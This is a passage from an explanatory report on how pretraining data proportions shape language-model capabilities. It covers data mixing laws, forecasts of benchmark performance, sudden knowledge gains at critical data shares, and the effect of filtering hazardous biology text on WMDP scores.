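The first two models predict general text equally well, but the one trained on educational pages, FineWeb-Edu, is far better at predicting the answers to exam questions. The model trained on the Pile has the lowest general loss of the three but does worse on the tests than the FineWeb-Edu model. MMLU accounts for more than four-fifths of the gap between the first two models' averages. A written test of virology knowledge would probably resemble MMLU more than HellaSwag.

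A curve fitted to the March model may therefore mislead an assessor about the June model, because the data changed between them. The experiments overstate the problem somewhat, because they replaced the whole corpus. Removing duplicates from the Pile moved the curve only slightly, and a modest change in proportions might also have little effect.

*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) found no such shift when it compared several strategies for expanding a training set at several model sizes. All the runs fell on a single curve from validation loss to benchmark performance. The two results may be compatible, since expanding a dataset presumably changes its subject matter less than replacing it does. Neither result shows how much the proportions must change before the old curve stops predicting benchmark performance.

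The balance between model size and training length can also make a general loss a less reliable guide to a particular skill. With a fixed amount of compute, a developer can train a larger model on fewer tokens or a smaller model on more. Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025), in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, looked for the best balance at nine compute budgets, using models of 40 million to 8 billion parameters. They measured the loss on the correct answers in 19 datasets, some testing factual knowledge and some testing code. The best balance for knowledge used a larger model and fewer training tokens than the best balance for code.

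Roberts and colleagues' standard mixture had 58 percent knowledge-rich text and 20 percent code, so the difference in best model size could have come from the data. To check, they varied the share of code from about 11 to more than 80 percent, and the share of knowledge-rich text from 22 to 85 percent. More text of the relevant kind lowered the loss on that skill and raised the best model size for it. But when they compared the two skills at equal shares, the best model size was still larger for knowledge. They suggest that facts are harder to compress than code. The mixture also had a large effect. At the smallest budget, adding code improved code performance by more than moving up to the next budget with the standard mixture did.

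Roberts and colleagues then measured the same models' losses on three general validation sets. As code replaced knowledge-rich text, the losses on two sets of web pages rose and the loss on a set of code files fell. The loss on each set closely tracked only one of the two skills, so a forecaster needs a separate curve for each skill. Two models with equal general losses may also differ in knowledge if one is larger and the other trained for longer. Roberts and colleagues varied the mixture only at their smallest compute budget, 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, which is about a thousandth of the compute used in the 7-billion-parameter test of the joint law.

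### Predicting tasks directly

One way to avoid a moving curve is to skip the domain loss and fit a formula for each task, as Chen and colleagues did in *Olmix* with small models trained for the purpose. Hamidieh, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy*, instead used 52 existing open models with known mixtures, from 70 million to 20 billion parameters. They sorted the training text into eight domains and fitted this law to each of 11 benchmarks:

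$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} \prod_k (u_k D)^{-\gamma_k u_k}$$

The first three terms come from the standard scaling law. The product at the end adjusts the data term for the mixture, where *uₖ* is the share of domain *k* and *γₖ* is its effect on the benchmark. A positive *γₖ* means that text from the domain lowers the loss faster than average text does. If *γₖ* is 0.1, a domain that makes up 10 percent of 100 billion tokens multiplies the data term by 0.79. Doubling its share lowers the factor to 0.62, not counting the effect of the text it displaces.

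On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the standard law explained 41 percent of the variation between models, and the new law explained 92 percent. Code and mathematics helped most, while books and encyclopedias hurt. The coefficient for mathematics (1.34) was almost three times the one for code (0.47), but the fit may not separate the two well, because developers who add one tend to add the other, and some of the models in the study came from experiments that removed both at once.

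Hamidieh and colleagues also added a term for each pair of domains. Code combined with science, and code combined with mathematics, helped more than their separate effects would suggest, and mathematics combined with books helped less. But the median R-squared rose only from 0.906 to 0.912. Both scores are probably too high, because several of the model families use one mixture at many sizes. When a model was left out of the fit, the fit often still included models from the same family trained on the same mixture.

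A better test is to train new models. For three benchmarks, the version without pair terms was used to find the mixtures with the best and worst predicted results. A model was then trained on each of these mixtures, and one on an even mixture. GSM8K consists of arithmetic word problems, and IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions. Scores are in bits per byte on the benchmark's answers, so lower is better.

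| Benchmark | Parameters | Predicted best | Even mixture | Predicted worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 30 million | 1.110 | 1.268 | 1.503 |
| HumanEval | 150 million | 0.721 | 0.868 | 1.058 |
| GSM8K | 30 million | 1.779 | 1.818 | 1.935 |
| GSM8K | 150 million | 1.402 | 1.643 | 1.591 |
| IFEval | 30 million | 1.513 | 1.451 | 1.551 |
| IFEval | 150 million | 1.324 | 1.366 | 1.365 |

The predicted best mixture beat the predicted worst one in all six comparisons. This was an easy test, since these were the two most extreme mixtures found using the law. The even mixture scored between them in only three comparisons. On IFEval, the smaller model did better with the even mixture than with the predicted best one, and on GSM8K, the larger model did better with the predicted worst mixture than with the even one. For coding, an assessor could use the estimates to predict whether a large change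 in the data would improve or worsen a model's performance. The estimates are much less reliable for the other two skills.

The law still predicts a loss on answers, not the share of questions a model gets right. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, predict accuracy itself, from training compute alone. If *Q* is the accuracy, adjusted for guessing, and *C* is the compute, then at a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters

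$$-\ln Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

With *α* at 0.3, a model that scores 30 percent would score about 55 percent with ten times the compute and 74 percent with a hundred times. The researchers fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ operations and used it to predict the scores of runs up to 6.7 times larger. Across 12 benchmarks, the predictions were off by an average of 2.0 percentage points, with errors ranging from 0.5 on a set of science questions to 5.6 on GSM8K.

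In a separate comparison, the direct formula was off by 1.5 points, while two methods that first predicted a loss and then converted it to a score were off by 4.4 and 4.7. Krajewski and colleagues attribute the difference to errors that build up over the two steps. This is evidence against two-step forecasts in general, though the S-shaped curve fitted well when they used measured losses instead of predicted ones.

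However, their formula has no term for the mixture. The main models trained on 75 percent web text, 15 percent code and 10 percent mathematics. When the researchers repeated the experiment with only C4, the filtered web pages, the formula still fitted eight of the benchmarks, but scores on code and mathematics stayed at chance. A forecast from compute would have badly overestimated those scores. The direct method is therefore more accurate for a developer scaling up a fixed mixture, but it is of little use to an assessor who knows only that the mixture has changed.

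The method also needs models that already do better than chance. Krajewski and colleagues fitted only runs that scored at least five points above chance, and found that extrapolation was unreliable below a compute threshold, which varied by task. Researchers disagree about whether sudden gains near such thresholds are artifacts of all-or-nothing scoring or reflect real changes in the model.

### Scoring the correct answer

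Measuring bits per byte on correct answers partly solves the problem of models that score at chance, because a model that gets every question wrong can still assign more probability to the right answers.

*Signal and Noise* (2025) compared bits per byte with the usual score on each benchmark. On 90 percent of the benchmarks, bits per byte from models with 150 million parameters more accurately predicted which of two models with one billion parameters would do better. It also reduced the error of scaling-law forecasts for a 13-billion-parameter model on 73 percent of the benchmarks. The improvement was greatest for tasks that small models couldn't do, mainly those that require a written answer. Bits per byte is probably the best measure available for small proxy models and a difficult hazard test.

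However, this measure ignores the wrong answers, so it can improve while the score does not. If a model raises the probability of the right answer from 0.20 to 0.30, but raises that of a wrong one from 0.25 to 0.35, it still chooses the wrong one. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) points out that the measure also depends on how many tokens a tokenizer produces per byte and how many bits the model uses to encode each token, although many researchers call it independent of the tokenizer. This matters little when one developer compares two models with the same tokenizer, but it affects comparisons between developers.

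Probabilities on worked solutions also contain information that a single average loss leaves out. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) ranked 18 reasoning models on six difficult benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming. The rank correlation between the models' loss on general web text and their benchmark scores was only 0.36. An earlier method, rBridge, which uses a weighted loss on expert solutions, did no better, with a correlation of 0.33.

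Their own method runs each model on the last 1,000 tokens of an expert solution. At every token, it records several statistics, such as whether the expert's choice was among the model's top five and how uncertain the model was. It gives more weight to some positions, such as rare words, and combines the results into a ranking. On benchmarks left out of the fit, the correlation was 0.81, while the best single statistic reached only 0.54.

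Patel and colleagues expect such statistics to reveal a capability early because a model that can't yet solve a problem may still recognize the right next step. An assessor could apply the method to a hazardous task if specialists wrote the solutions, though those solutions would themselves be dangerous. The assessor would also have to get the ranking weights from other tasks on which the models' scores were available. Like RegMix, the method produces only a ranking.

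### Tasks without a reference answer

All these measures compare the model with a text that someone has already written. An agent, a model that acts through software over many steps, has no such text to match. Two agents can fix the same bug by reading different files in a different order. A model that assigns low probability to one recorded solution may assign higher probability to another.

A high probability on a recorded solution can mislead too, because the model predicts each step from the correct earlier steps. When the model works alone, its earlier mistakes affect what it does next. If it had a 99 percent chance of getting each of 50 steps right and could never recover from an error, it would finish 61 percent of the time. With a 98 percent chance per step, it would finish only 36 percent of the time. Real agents do recover from some errors, but a recorded solution doesn't test that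 ability.

General benchmarks are a poor substitute for domain-specific tests. *APTBench* (2025) compared six models with MMLU scores between 86 and 88 and found that their scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix, differed by as much as 30 points. Later training may explain some of that gap, because the study used MMLU scores from before it and SWE-bench scores from after it. *APTBench* converts successful agent runs into multiple-choice and completion questions that a model can answer straight after pretraining. These questions follow steps another agent took, so they don't test whether the model can complete the task on its own.

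Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, tested models on the actual tasks before post-training. They gave each model the first few steps of another model's attempt, without revealing the solution, and let it continue from there. They gave it one hint if it repeated itself or tried to submit without editing anything. They tracked a model with 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active, through five stages of pretraining. Its success rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 10 to 27 percent in the third stage, then only to 31 percent by the end of the fifth.

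The third stage was the first to include records of agents at work, so the change of data may explain most of the jump. But the developers also lengthened the context from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens in that stage, and long tasks need a long context. The experiment can't separate the two effects. The score also depends on the agent program used to run the model. Another model, Qwen3.5-9B, solved 22 percent of the tasks with one program and 33 percent with another, so a single loss can't correspond to a single score.

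According to Qin and colleagues, developers nonetheless use losses as a guide to agent ability. Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, used the loss on a codebase to help select the base model for its Composer 2, and DeepSeek has explored the loss on recorded agent runs. That is reasonable for choosing between candidates, but an assessor has to know whether the chosen model can finish the task. Running the task on early checkpoints tests this more directly, but is possible only once the large training run is under way. Running it on small proxies would reveal little. The weakest model under each agent program in the study had 26 to 30 billion parameters and solved only 4 to 7 percent of the bugs, so a proxy with 30 million parameters would almost certainly solve none, whatever its mixture.

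## Can a small change in proportions cause a sudden gain?

A small change in proportions can cause a sudden gain if the domain's text consists of many facts, or many examples of one task, that are about equally common. In controlled experiments, models learned almost nothing from such text until its share passed a critical proportion, and learned much of it just above that proportion. The loss also drops abruptly, so the steep relationship between loss and score is not the only cause. In broad domains such as web pages or code, the loss changes smoothly. One theory, in which different kinds of text compete for a model's limited capacity, explains both cases.

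### Why loss usually changes smoothly

Dai and Zheng derived their two formulas by modeling each domain as a long list of skills, which can be anything from a rule of grammar to a specialized fact. The frequency of the *k*-th most common skill is proportional to 1/*k^α*, a power law, so a few skills are very common and most are rare. Domains largely share their common skills, but each has rare skills of its own.

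A model has room for a limited number of skills, and it either learns a skill or doesn't. Training favors the skills that lower the total loss most, so within each domain *i* the model learns the common ones, down to some cutoff *xᵢ*. The skills beyond the cutoff add to the loss:

$$L_i = E_i + \frac{c_i}{x_i^{\,b_i}}$$

Here *bᵢ* is *αᵢ* − 1, and *Eᵢ* and *cᵢ* are constants. As in the capacity-aware law, training divides the model's capacity among the domains to minimize the weighted average of their losses. When one domain's share rises, it takes capacity from the others.

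The table shows how this works for two invented domains that differ only in their shares. It sets *b* at 0.5 and leaves out any skills the domains have in common.

| Share of the first domain | Its part of the capacity | Its reducible loss, relative to a 1% share |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.5% | 1.00 |
| 2% | 6.9% | 0.80 |
| 5% | 12.3% | 0.60 |
| 10% | 18.8% | 0.49 |
| 20% | 28.4% | 0.40 |
| 50% | 50.0% | 0.30 |

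The domain loss falls smoothly as the domain's share of the mixture grows, because the domain contains skills of every frequency and each small increase in the share makes a few more of the rare ones worth learning. A single skill still goes from unlearned to learned at a definite point, but the loss averages over so many skills that it doesn't jump when one is learned.

On its own, this formula implies that the best training mixture always has the same proportions as the test text, which experiments contradict. Dai and Zheng therefore added a second term, which shrinks as the model sees more tokens from the domain. They fitted the combined formula to models of 122 million parameters trained on 10 billion tokens, and used it to choose a mixture for a model of one billion parameters trained on 30 billion tokens. That mixture did as well as one from the additive law, which its developers had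 fitted to runs that included the larger scale. This suggests that competition for capacity helps explain how the best mixture changes with size, though the test compared mixtures and did not check the predicted losses.

Real domains also share some rare skills, contrary to the theory. In a test on simulated data, the fitting error stayed low even when 40 percent of the rare skills overlapped. The power law matters more for sudden gains, because if thousands of skills in a domain had nearly the same frequency, a small increase in the domain's share of the mixture would make them all worth learning at the same time.

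### The biography experiments

Gu, Lyu and colleagues tested this in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025). They invented hundreds of thousands of people and gave each one a random birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer. Five sentences state these facts about each person, and the order and wording change each time they appear in training. The rest of the training text came from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. They counted a fact as memorized if the model could complete a sentence such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is" with exactly the right words. Because the facts are random, the model can't learn them from the web text, and guessing gets about 0.4 percent right.

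The table shows results for 70-million-parameter models trained for 32 billion tokens on web text and 320,000 biographies. Each figure is an average over three runs.

| Share of biographies | Facts memorized |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4% |
| 15% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 7.3% |
| 35% | 27.5% |
| 40% | 40.4% |
| 45% | 58.1% |

Doubling the share of biographies from 10 to 20 percent had no effect, but raising it from 25 to 35 percent took the model from learning almost none of the facts to learning more than a quarter of them. The change was more abrupt in models with 410 million parameters trained on 1.28 million biographies. Their accuracy was still at chance when the share was 30 percent, and it reached 80 percent when the share was 40 percent. Gu and colleagues tested no shares in between, so this could be a true jump or a steep climb.

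When the share of biographies was fixed and model size varied from 14 million to 410 million parameters, accuracy again stayed near zero up to a certain size and then rose quickly above 60 percent. The larger the share of biographies, the smaller the model that could learn them.

Researchers disagree about whether sudden gains are artifacts of all-or-nothing scoring. In this case, the scoring explains at most part of the gain, because the loss on held-out biographies also dropped sharply at the critical proportion.

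Training for longer barely helped below the threshold. At a share of 20 percent, Gu and colleagues trained the 70-million-parameter model for 16 times as long, with about 3,000 passes over each biography, and it still did no better than guessing. Nor did the 410-million-parameter model after four times the usual training and about 200 passes over each biography. Above a share of 40 percent, halving the share roughly doubled the training needed to reach a given accuracy, as expected if a model learns a fact after a certain number of exposures. Below 40 percent, the training needed rose much faster as the share fell. At 25 percent, reaching 40 percent accuracy took more than twice as many steps as even an exponential curve fitted to the higher shares predicted.

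This differs from the repetition laws described earlier, in which the value of repeated text declines gradually. Under those laws, the thousandth pass over a text has little effect, but the first few still lower the loss.

Gu and colleagues found the same pattern in two simple reasoning tasks. For the first, they took OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, and replaced every page containing the word "slope" with worked examples of calculating the slope between two points. The model saw less than 5 percent of the possible problems, yet above the threshold it solved about 60 percent of new ones, so it had learned a method and not just memorized answers.

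The second task was to find the largest of 30 numbers. Examples of it made up less than 0.02 percent of OpenWebMath, so they were only about 0.01 percent of the training text even when OpenWebMath was half the mixture. Again, the models went from failure to success as the share of OpenWebMath increased. This result is more relevant to an assessor than the one for biographies, which needed shares that no developer would give to a single narrow subject. A developer's disclosure would list the whole collection as "mathematics", and a modest increase in that figure could be enough to pass the threshold at which a model learns one small task within it.

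### Why equally common facts become worth learning together

Gu and colleagues explain the threshold by treating a well-trained model as a packer with a bag of limited size, who fills it with whatever is worth most per unit of space. Measure the model's capacity, *M*, in bits of stored information. The argument then has four steps:

1. Suppose the domain has a share *r* of the training text, and each fact comes up with frequency *p* within the domain. Its frequency in the whole mixture is *rp*, and each bit the model stores about it lowers the average loss by *rp*.
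2. All the facts are equally common, so the last bit spent on them saves as much as the first.
3. Web text gives diminishing returns. If the loss on it falls as *A*/*M^α*, one more bit saves (1 − *r*)*Aα*/*M*^(*α*+1), which shrinks as the model grows.
4. The model therefore spends its capacity on web text until the saving there has dropped to *rp*. If it runs out of capacity first, it stores no facts at all. Otherwise, it spends all the remaining capacity on facts until it has stored every one.

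The threshold is where the two savings are equal. For a small share, this gives the critical proportion:

$$r_{\text{crit}} \approx \frac{A\alpha}{p\,M^{\alpha+1}}$$

Above this proportion, every fact is worth learning, but the model still has to make room for the facts by learning less from web text. This is why the smaller models' accuracy rose over a range of proportions.

The models that failed had more than enough capacity to store the biographies. The five facts about each person take about 46 bits, so 320,000 people need about 15 million bits, not counting their names. Gu and colleagues cite an estimate by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li that a model can store about two bits per parameter, or 140 million bits for the 70-million-parameter model. The biographies would have filled only about a tenth of that, but the web text was a better use of the capacity.

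The formula also shows how a larger model can acquire a capability from an unchanged mixture. Gu and colleagues estimated *α* at 0.283 from the loss on web text, so a model with ten times the capacity has a critical proportion about 19 times lower. Suppose the critical proportion for a set of virology papers is 5 percent in the March model, but the papers make up only 1 percent of the mixture. The model learns none of the facts in them. In a successor ten times larger, the critical proportion is about 0.26 percent, so 1 percent is well above it. A successor 3.5 times larger would have a critical proportion of about 1 percent.

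They repeated the experiment with models of 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and accuracy again rose sharply at a certain share. This is weaker support for the theory than it seems. To save compute, they trained the largest model on only one billion tokens, too few to produce the well-trained model that the theory assumes. They also used only 10,000 biographies, which fill a negligible fraction of its capacity. The threshold in that run may depend more on how often the model saw each fact than on competition for capacity.

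### Testing the formula

The formula predicts that the minimum frequency a fact needs falls as a power of model size, with an exponent of *α* + 1, or 1.283. To test this, Gu and colleagues divided 10,000 biographies into 100 groups, from very common to very rare, and mixed them with web text so that the biographies made up 1 percent of the total. For each model size, they found the frequency at which accuracy first dropped below 80 percent. This frequency fell with an exponent of 1.152.

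That is close to the prediction, but the difference grows when extrapolating to larger models. For a model ten times larger, the threshold falls 14-fold with the measured exponent and 19-fold with the predicted exponent. For a model a thousand times larger, it falls about 2,900-fold and 7,100-fold, respectively.

Gu and colleagues also checked the formula on open models trained on real text, using PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions about facts from Wikidata. Nobody knows exactly how often each fact appeared in the training data, so they used monthly views of the matching Wikipedia page as a proxy. They then found the popularity above which each model answered 60 percent of the questions correctly. Within the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, this threshold generally decreased as models grew, following a straight line on logarithmic scales. The slope differed between families, which they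 attribute to differences in architecture and training data.

The line still held roughly for 30 models from several families, and it predicted the thresholds of the OLMo models, which were left out of the fit. But the scatter was wide. Using the line in reverse to estimate GPT-4's size from its answers gave 514 billion parameters, with a 95 percent interval from 80 billion to 3.3 trillion. Page views are also only a rough guide to frequency. The check shows that rarer facts need larger models, but it doesn't show that any model learns them suddenly.

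### Crossing the threshold at a fixed share

In the formula, the domain's share of the mixture always appears multiplied by *p*, the frequency of each fact within the domain. A developer can therefore push facts over the threshold by making each one more frequent, without changing the domain's share.

One way is to remove some of the facts. Gu and colleagues trained 410-million-parameter models with biographies at 20 percent of the mixture and varied the number of people they covered. Accuracy appears to be measured over the full set of 1.28 million people.

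| People included | Facts memorized |
|---|---|
| 1,280,000 | 0.4% |
| 800,000 | 1.2% |
| 720,000 | 39.8% |
| 640,000 | 37.5% |
| 320,000 | 23.5% |

Cutting the number of people in the biographies from 800,000 to 720,000 raised accuracy from 1 to 40 percent, the most sudden change in the study, even though the mixture proportions were the same in both runs. Raising the biographies' share of the mixture to 30 percent while keeping everyone in taught the model nothing about the biographies and lowered its average score on five general tasks by 1.5 points.

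Ye, Feldman and Talwar (2026) also found in *Cram Less to Fit More* that models recall more facts when developers select which ones to train on. Whenever the training data contains more factual information than a model can hold, the model recalls fewer facts than its capacity would allow, and the shortfall is worse when some facts are much more common than others.

The other way is to rewrite the facts more compactly, so that the same number of tokens can repeat each one more often. Gu and colleagues tried this on real Wikipedia biographies of about 275,000 people. They condensed each biography into a short line with the person's name, birth date and occupation, and added these lines to the original articles, keeping the two together at 10 percent of the mixture. They then continued training an existing 410-million-parameter model on the mixture.

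When the short lines amounted to 10 percent of the original biographical text, each fact appeared about twice as often and the model learned four times as many facts. At 30 percent, each fact appeared about three times as often and the model learned 20 times as many. Its average score on general tasks was only about 0.2 points lower than with the original articles alone. Many developers already use language models to rewrite specialized text as summaries or questions and answers. An assessor who tracks only the share of biomedical text would miss a switch from full papers to summaries, even though that switch could matter more than doubling the share.

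*How to inject knowledge efficiently?* (2025) describes a second threshold, beyond which repeating the same knowledge more often makes memorization collapse. Larger models reached this threshold at a lower frequency of repetition. The threshold followed a regular law, fitted to models of 137 million to 3 billion parameters, so small models could help to predict it for larger ones.

### Later evidence on other tasks

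The strongest support from a different team comes from Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*. They trained models of 163 million parameters to answer questions such as which of two countries is larger. The training text was mostly natural, with 0, 0.01, 0.1 or 1 percent made up of sentences that correctly answered such questions. At 0.01 percent, the models never learned to compare areas and settled on picking a country by its position in the question. At 0.1 percent, they began answering by true area after about 2,500 training steps, and at 1 percent, within the first 1,000.

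A hazardous topic might have a share much closer to these than to the 30 percent in the biography experiments. But each share was ten times the one before, so the experiment places a threshold between 0.01 and 0.1 percent but can't show how sharp it is. The runs were also short, at about 1.1 billion tokens of text, and the models might have learned from the smaller share with longer training.

Chan and colleagues then looked at OLMo 2 models, which were trained on natural text without any added examples. The 1- and 7-billion-parameter models never learned to compare countries by area during the main stage of pretraining. The 13-billion-parameter model learned to after about a trillion tokens, and the 32-billion-parameter model after about 400 billion. Even a proxy model 200 times larger than the Olmo 3 team's 30-million-parameter proxies would have shown no sign of this ability.

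Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, reached a similar conclusion with models of 4 million to 4 billion parameters. They inserted two artificial tasks into ordinary pretraining text, from about 1,000 examples per batch to one every ten batches. Only the larger models learned the rare tasks. In a simplified mathematical version of the problem, they proved that a model keeps a rare skill only if that skill is worth more than the least valuable common skill the model has room for. This is the same trade-off as in the biography theory.

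Their explanation also involves forgetting. A small model learns a little from each rare example, but updates from ordinary text overwrite it before the next one arrives. A larger model retains enough to build on. When Huang and colleagues grouped the same total number of examples into widely spaced bunches, the models learned less. So the threshold depends partly on how evenly a developer spreads the rare text through training, which neither the mixture proportions nor the formula for the critical proportion includes.

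### How much real data blurs the transition

Gu and colleagues warn that the transition may be less visible in real datasets, because a dataset like Wikipedia contains both simple facts and difficult scientific theories, and each kind of knowledge may have its own threshold. They argue that the result still holds for individual facts and procedures. A gradual rise in the average could then consist of many separate jumps, as in Dai and Zheng's account.

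Data on real models fits that description. In *Predictable Confabulations* (2026), Smith, Shock and colleagues asked language models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and scored how much of each reference was genuine. They used the number of academic works on a topic to estimate how well the training data covered it. Across 16 open models of 1 to 405 billion parameters, the scores followed a smooth S-shaped curve in the logarithms of model size and topic coverage, which together explained 60 percent of the variation. Within single model families, a similar fit explained 74 to 94 percent.

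Scores rose gradually. On a quality scale from 0 to 1, ten times as many parameters raised the score by about 0.22 in the Llama family, while ten times as many works on a topic raised it by about 0.08. This is evidence against a jump in overall knowledge of a subject each time a developer adds some text about it. It is weaker evidence about a fixed set of facts because, as Smith and colleagues point out, more papers on a topic mostly bring new facts instead of repeating the old ones. The smallest models also showed a floor effect, inventing nearly everything.

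Whether an assessor should expect a smooth rise or a jump therefore depends on how varied the knowledge behind a capability is. A broad test of virology draws on facts that range from common to rare, so scores on it will probably improve gradually. A single laboratory protocol, described in a few dozen similar documents, is more like the biographies, so a jump is more likely. A task that needs several such pieces of knowledge at once could remain impossible until the model learns the last of them, though none of these experiments tested that.

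### Which forecasts fail

A smooth law fitted only to mixtures below the threshold does not predict the sudden gain. If a developer had trained the 70-million-parameter models on mixtures with 10, 15 and 20 percent biographies, all three would have scored 0.4 percent. The exponential law, or any other smooth formula fitted to those runs, would have predicted about the same score for a mixture with 40 percent biographies, but models trained on that mixture memorized 40 percent of the facts. Testing the formula on held-out mixtures from the same 10 to 20 percent range would not have revealed the problem, even if its predictions there were accurate.

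Small proxies can also miss a sudden gain that occurs when the developer changes the size of the model instead of the mixture. Gu and colleagues suggest this as a reason why mixtures chosen on small models sometimes perform worse than expected on larger ones.

An accurate forecast of domain loss can also miss a sudden gain. Suppose a set of dangerous facts makes up 0.1 percent of the tokens in biomedical papers, and a model's loss on those tokens falls from 5.0 to 0.5 when it learns them. The loss on biomedical papers as a whole then falls by only 0.0045, much less than the usual error of a data mixing law. An assessor would have to measure the loss on those facts separately to see the change.

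Forecasts for broad domains still work, because the loss on a broad domain is an average over skills of every frequency. The threshold itself may also be predictable, since the critical proportion follows a power law in model size. A developer could train models of several sizes, find the proportion at which each one starts to learn a particular set of facts, and extrapolate to larger models. This requires proxy models large enough to learn the facts at some proportion, even one far higher than the developer would use in the real mixture.

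Suppose the critical proportion for a model of one billion parameters is 10 percent. For a model of 100 billion, the exponent measured on biographies gives a critical proportion of about 0.05 percent, and the theoretical exponent gives about 0.03 percent. If such text makes up 0.5 percent of the real mixture, both exponents predict that the large model will learn it, even though a one-billion-parameter model trained on the same mixture would show no sign of learning it. If it makes up 0.04 percent, the two exponents give opposite predictions. The calculation also assumes that each fact is as common within the text as it was in the small runs, which only someone with access to the data could check.

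## What happens to hazardous capabilities when data is added or removed?

Removing nearly all the text about a hazardous subject can reduce a model's factual knowledge of it to the level of guessing. Removing hacking material seems to reduce hacking ability much less if the model still trains on plenty of ordinary code. The evidence comes from developers and researchers who filtered a domain out of the training data, which sets its share close to zero. Filtering is the closest thing to a direct test of how a mixture affects dangerous capabilities, because the mixture studies described so far used harmless text.

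### Filtering out biology

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed public test. Its 6.9-billion-parameter models were trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then 50 billion tokens of more specialized midtraining text. One model was trained on all the data. The others were trained on filtered versions, with text repeated to bring the total back to 550 billion tokens.

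The filter first searched for about 6,000 terms typical of writing on biological threats. The search covered more than 400 million documents, according to *Deep Ignorance*, a shorter account from EleutherAI, the research group that released the models. The filter flagged any document with at least two of the terms. A small classifier then scored the flagged documents so that the filter could keep the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1 percent as much compute as training.

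In the strictest version, O'Brien and colleagues discarded every suspect document without using the classifier, which removed 8.4 percent of the pretraining documents and 9.4 percent of the midtraining documents. In a weaker version, they used the classifier on the midtraining data and discarded only 5.0 percent of the documents. Because the classifier cleared nearly half of the suspect midtraining documents, 8.4 percent is probably well above the true share of hazardous text in pretraining. It is also a share of documents rather than tokens, so an assessor couldn't use it directly in a data mixing law.

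The effect was measured with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is harmless in itself but closely related to knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. The unfiltered model got about half of the questions right, while random guessing would get a quarter. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46 percent, so a model can score almost as well without knowing any biology.

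O'Brien and colleagues therefore ran two stricter tests. The first dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The second hid the options and compared the probabilities the model gave to each answer separately. The filtered models did worse than the unfiltered model on the first test and no better than chance on the second. Filtering did not noticeably lower their scores on general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension.

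This is strong evidence that removing a domain can stop a model from learning that domain's facts. It is weaker evidence that the model is less dangerous because, as O'Brien and colleagues point out, WMDP-Bio measures only factual knowledge, and an attacker might need other abilities, such as interpreting images and using software tools.

### A smaller effect at Anthropic

Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found a much smaller effect in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. They trained pairs of models from scratch, filtering text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of the data for one model in each pair. Both models in a pair trained on the same number of documents. The filter lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Random guessing gets 25 percent, so the filter removed a third of the accuracy above chance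 (2.9 of 8.7 points). Scores on general knowledge, code and prose did not fall significantly.

The effect may be smaller partly because the unfiltered model scored only slightly better than chance, so filtering had little knowledge to remove. The filters also differed. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too much, whereas the Anthropic team chose a threshold that did not significantly lower scores on ordinary chemistry and biology. The Anthropic team does not say how much text its filter removed. Some hazardous text may have remained, or general science knowledge may have been enough to answer some of the questions.

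A classifier's accuracy on labeled examples also poorly predicted whether filtering worked. The team's most accurate classifier scored 0.96 out of 1 on documents written by a language model for the test. But when the team used it to double-check documents flagged by a classifier that needed less compute, the model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on the hazardous questions than a model trained on unfiltered data. The team suggests this happened because real pretraining documents differ from the artificial ones. An assessor who knows only that a developer filtered its data can't tell whether the model lost all of its hazardous knowledge, a third of it or none.

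Most developers disclose little more than that. O'Brien and colleagues found that several, including OpenAI, had mentioned filtering their pretraining data for harmful content, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result. A year later, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) raised a similar criticism of model cards, the documents developers publish with their models.

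### Filtering and model size

Scaling laws for mixtures disagree on whether a change in data matters more or less in a large model. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) provides evidence on this question. Their models were too small to show any sign of dangerous capabilities, so they removed medical text instead of hazardous text, while trying to keep closely related knowledge such as biology.

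In one study, researchers trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages and compared two kinds of filter. A document filter deletes whole pages, while a token filter removes only the medical words and passages from a page. For each filter, the researchers calculated how much compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss on medical text. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained with the document filter did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the compute. The model trained with the token filter did only as well as one trained with less than 1/7,000 of the compute.

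The second figure, a ratio of 7,000, is rough because it seems to require extending the unfiltered trend below the smallest model in this range. If tokens increase in proportion to parameters, compute grows with the square of model size, and the largest of these models took only about 870 times as much compute as the smallest.

The direction of the trend matters more to an assessor. The gap in medical loss between filtered and unfiltered models grew with size, whereas it would stay constant under the additive law and shrink under the capacity-aware law. This is probably because larger models learn rarer medical facts, which are less likely to appear in the ordinary text that remains. Small proxy models could then underestimate how much a large model loses when a developer removes a domain, and how much it gains when one is added. Both laws were designed for more moderate changes in mixture,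 though, so the result doesn't show that they are wrong within their usual range.

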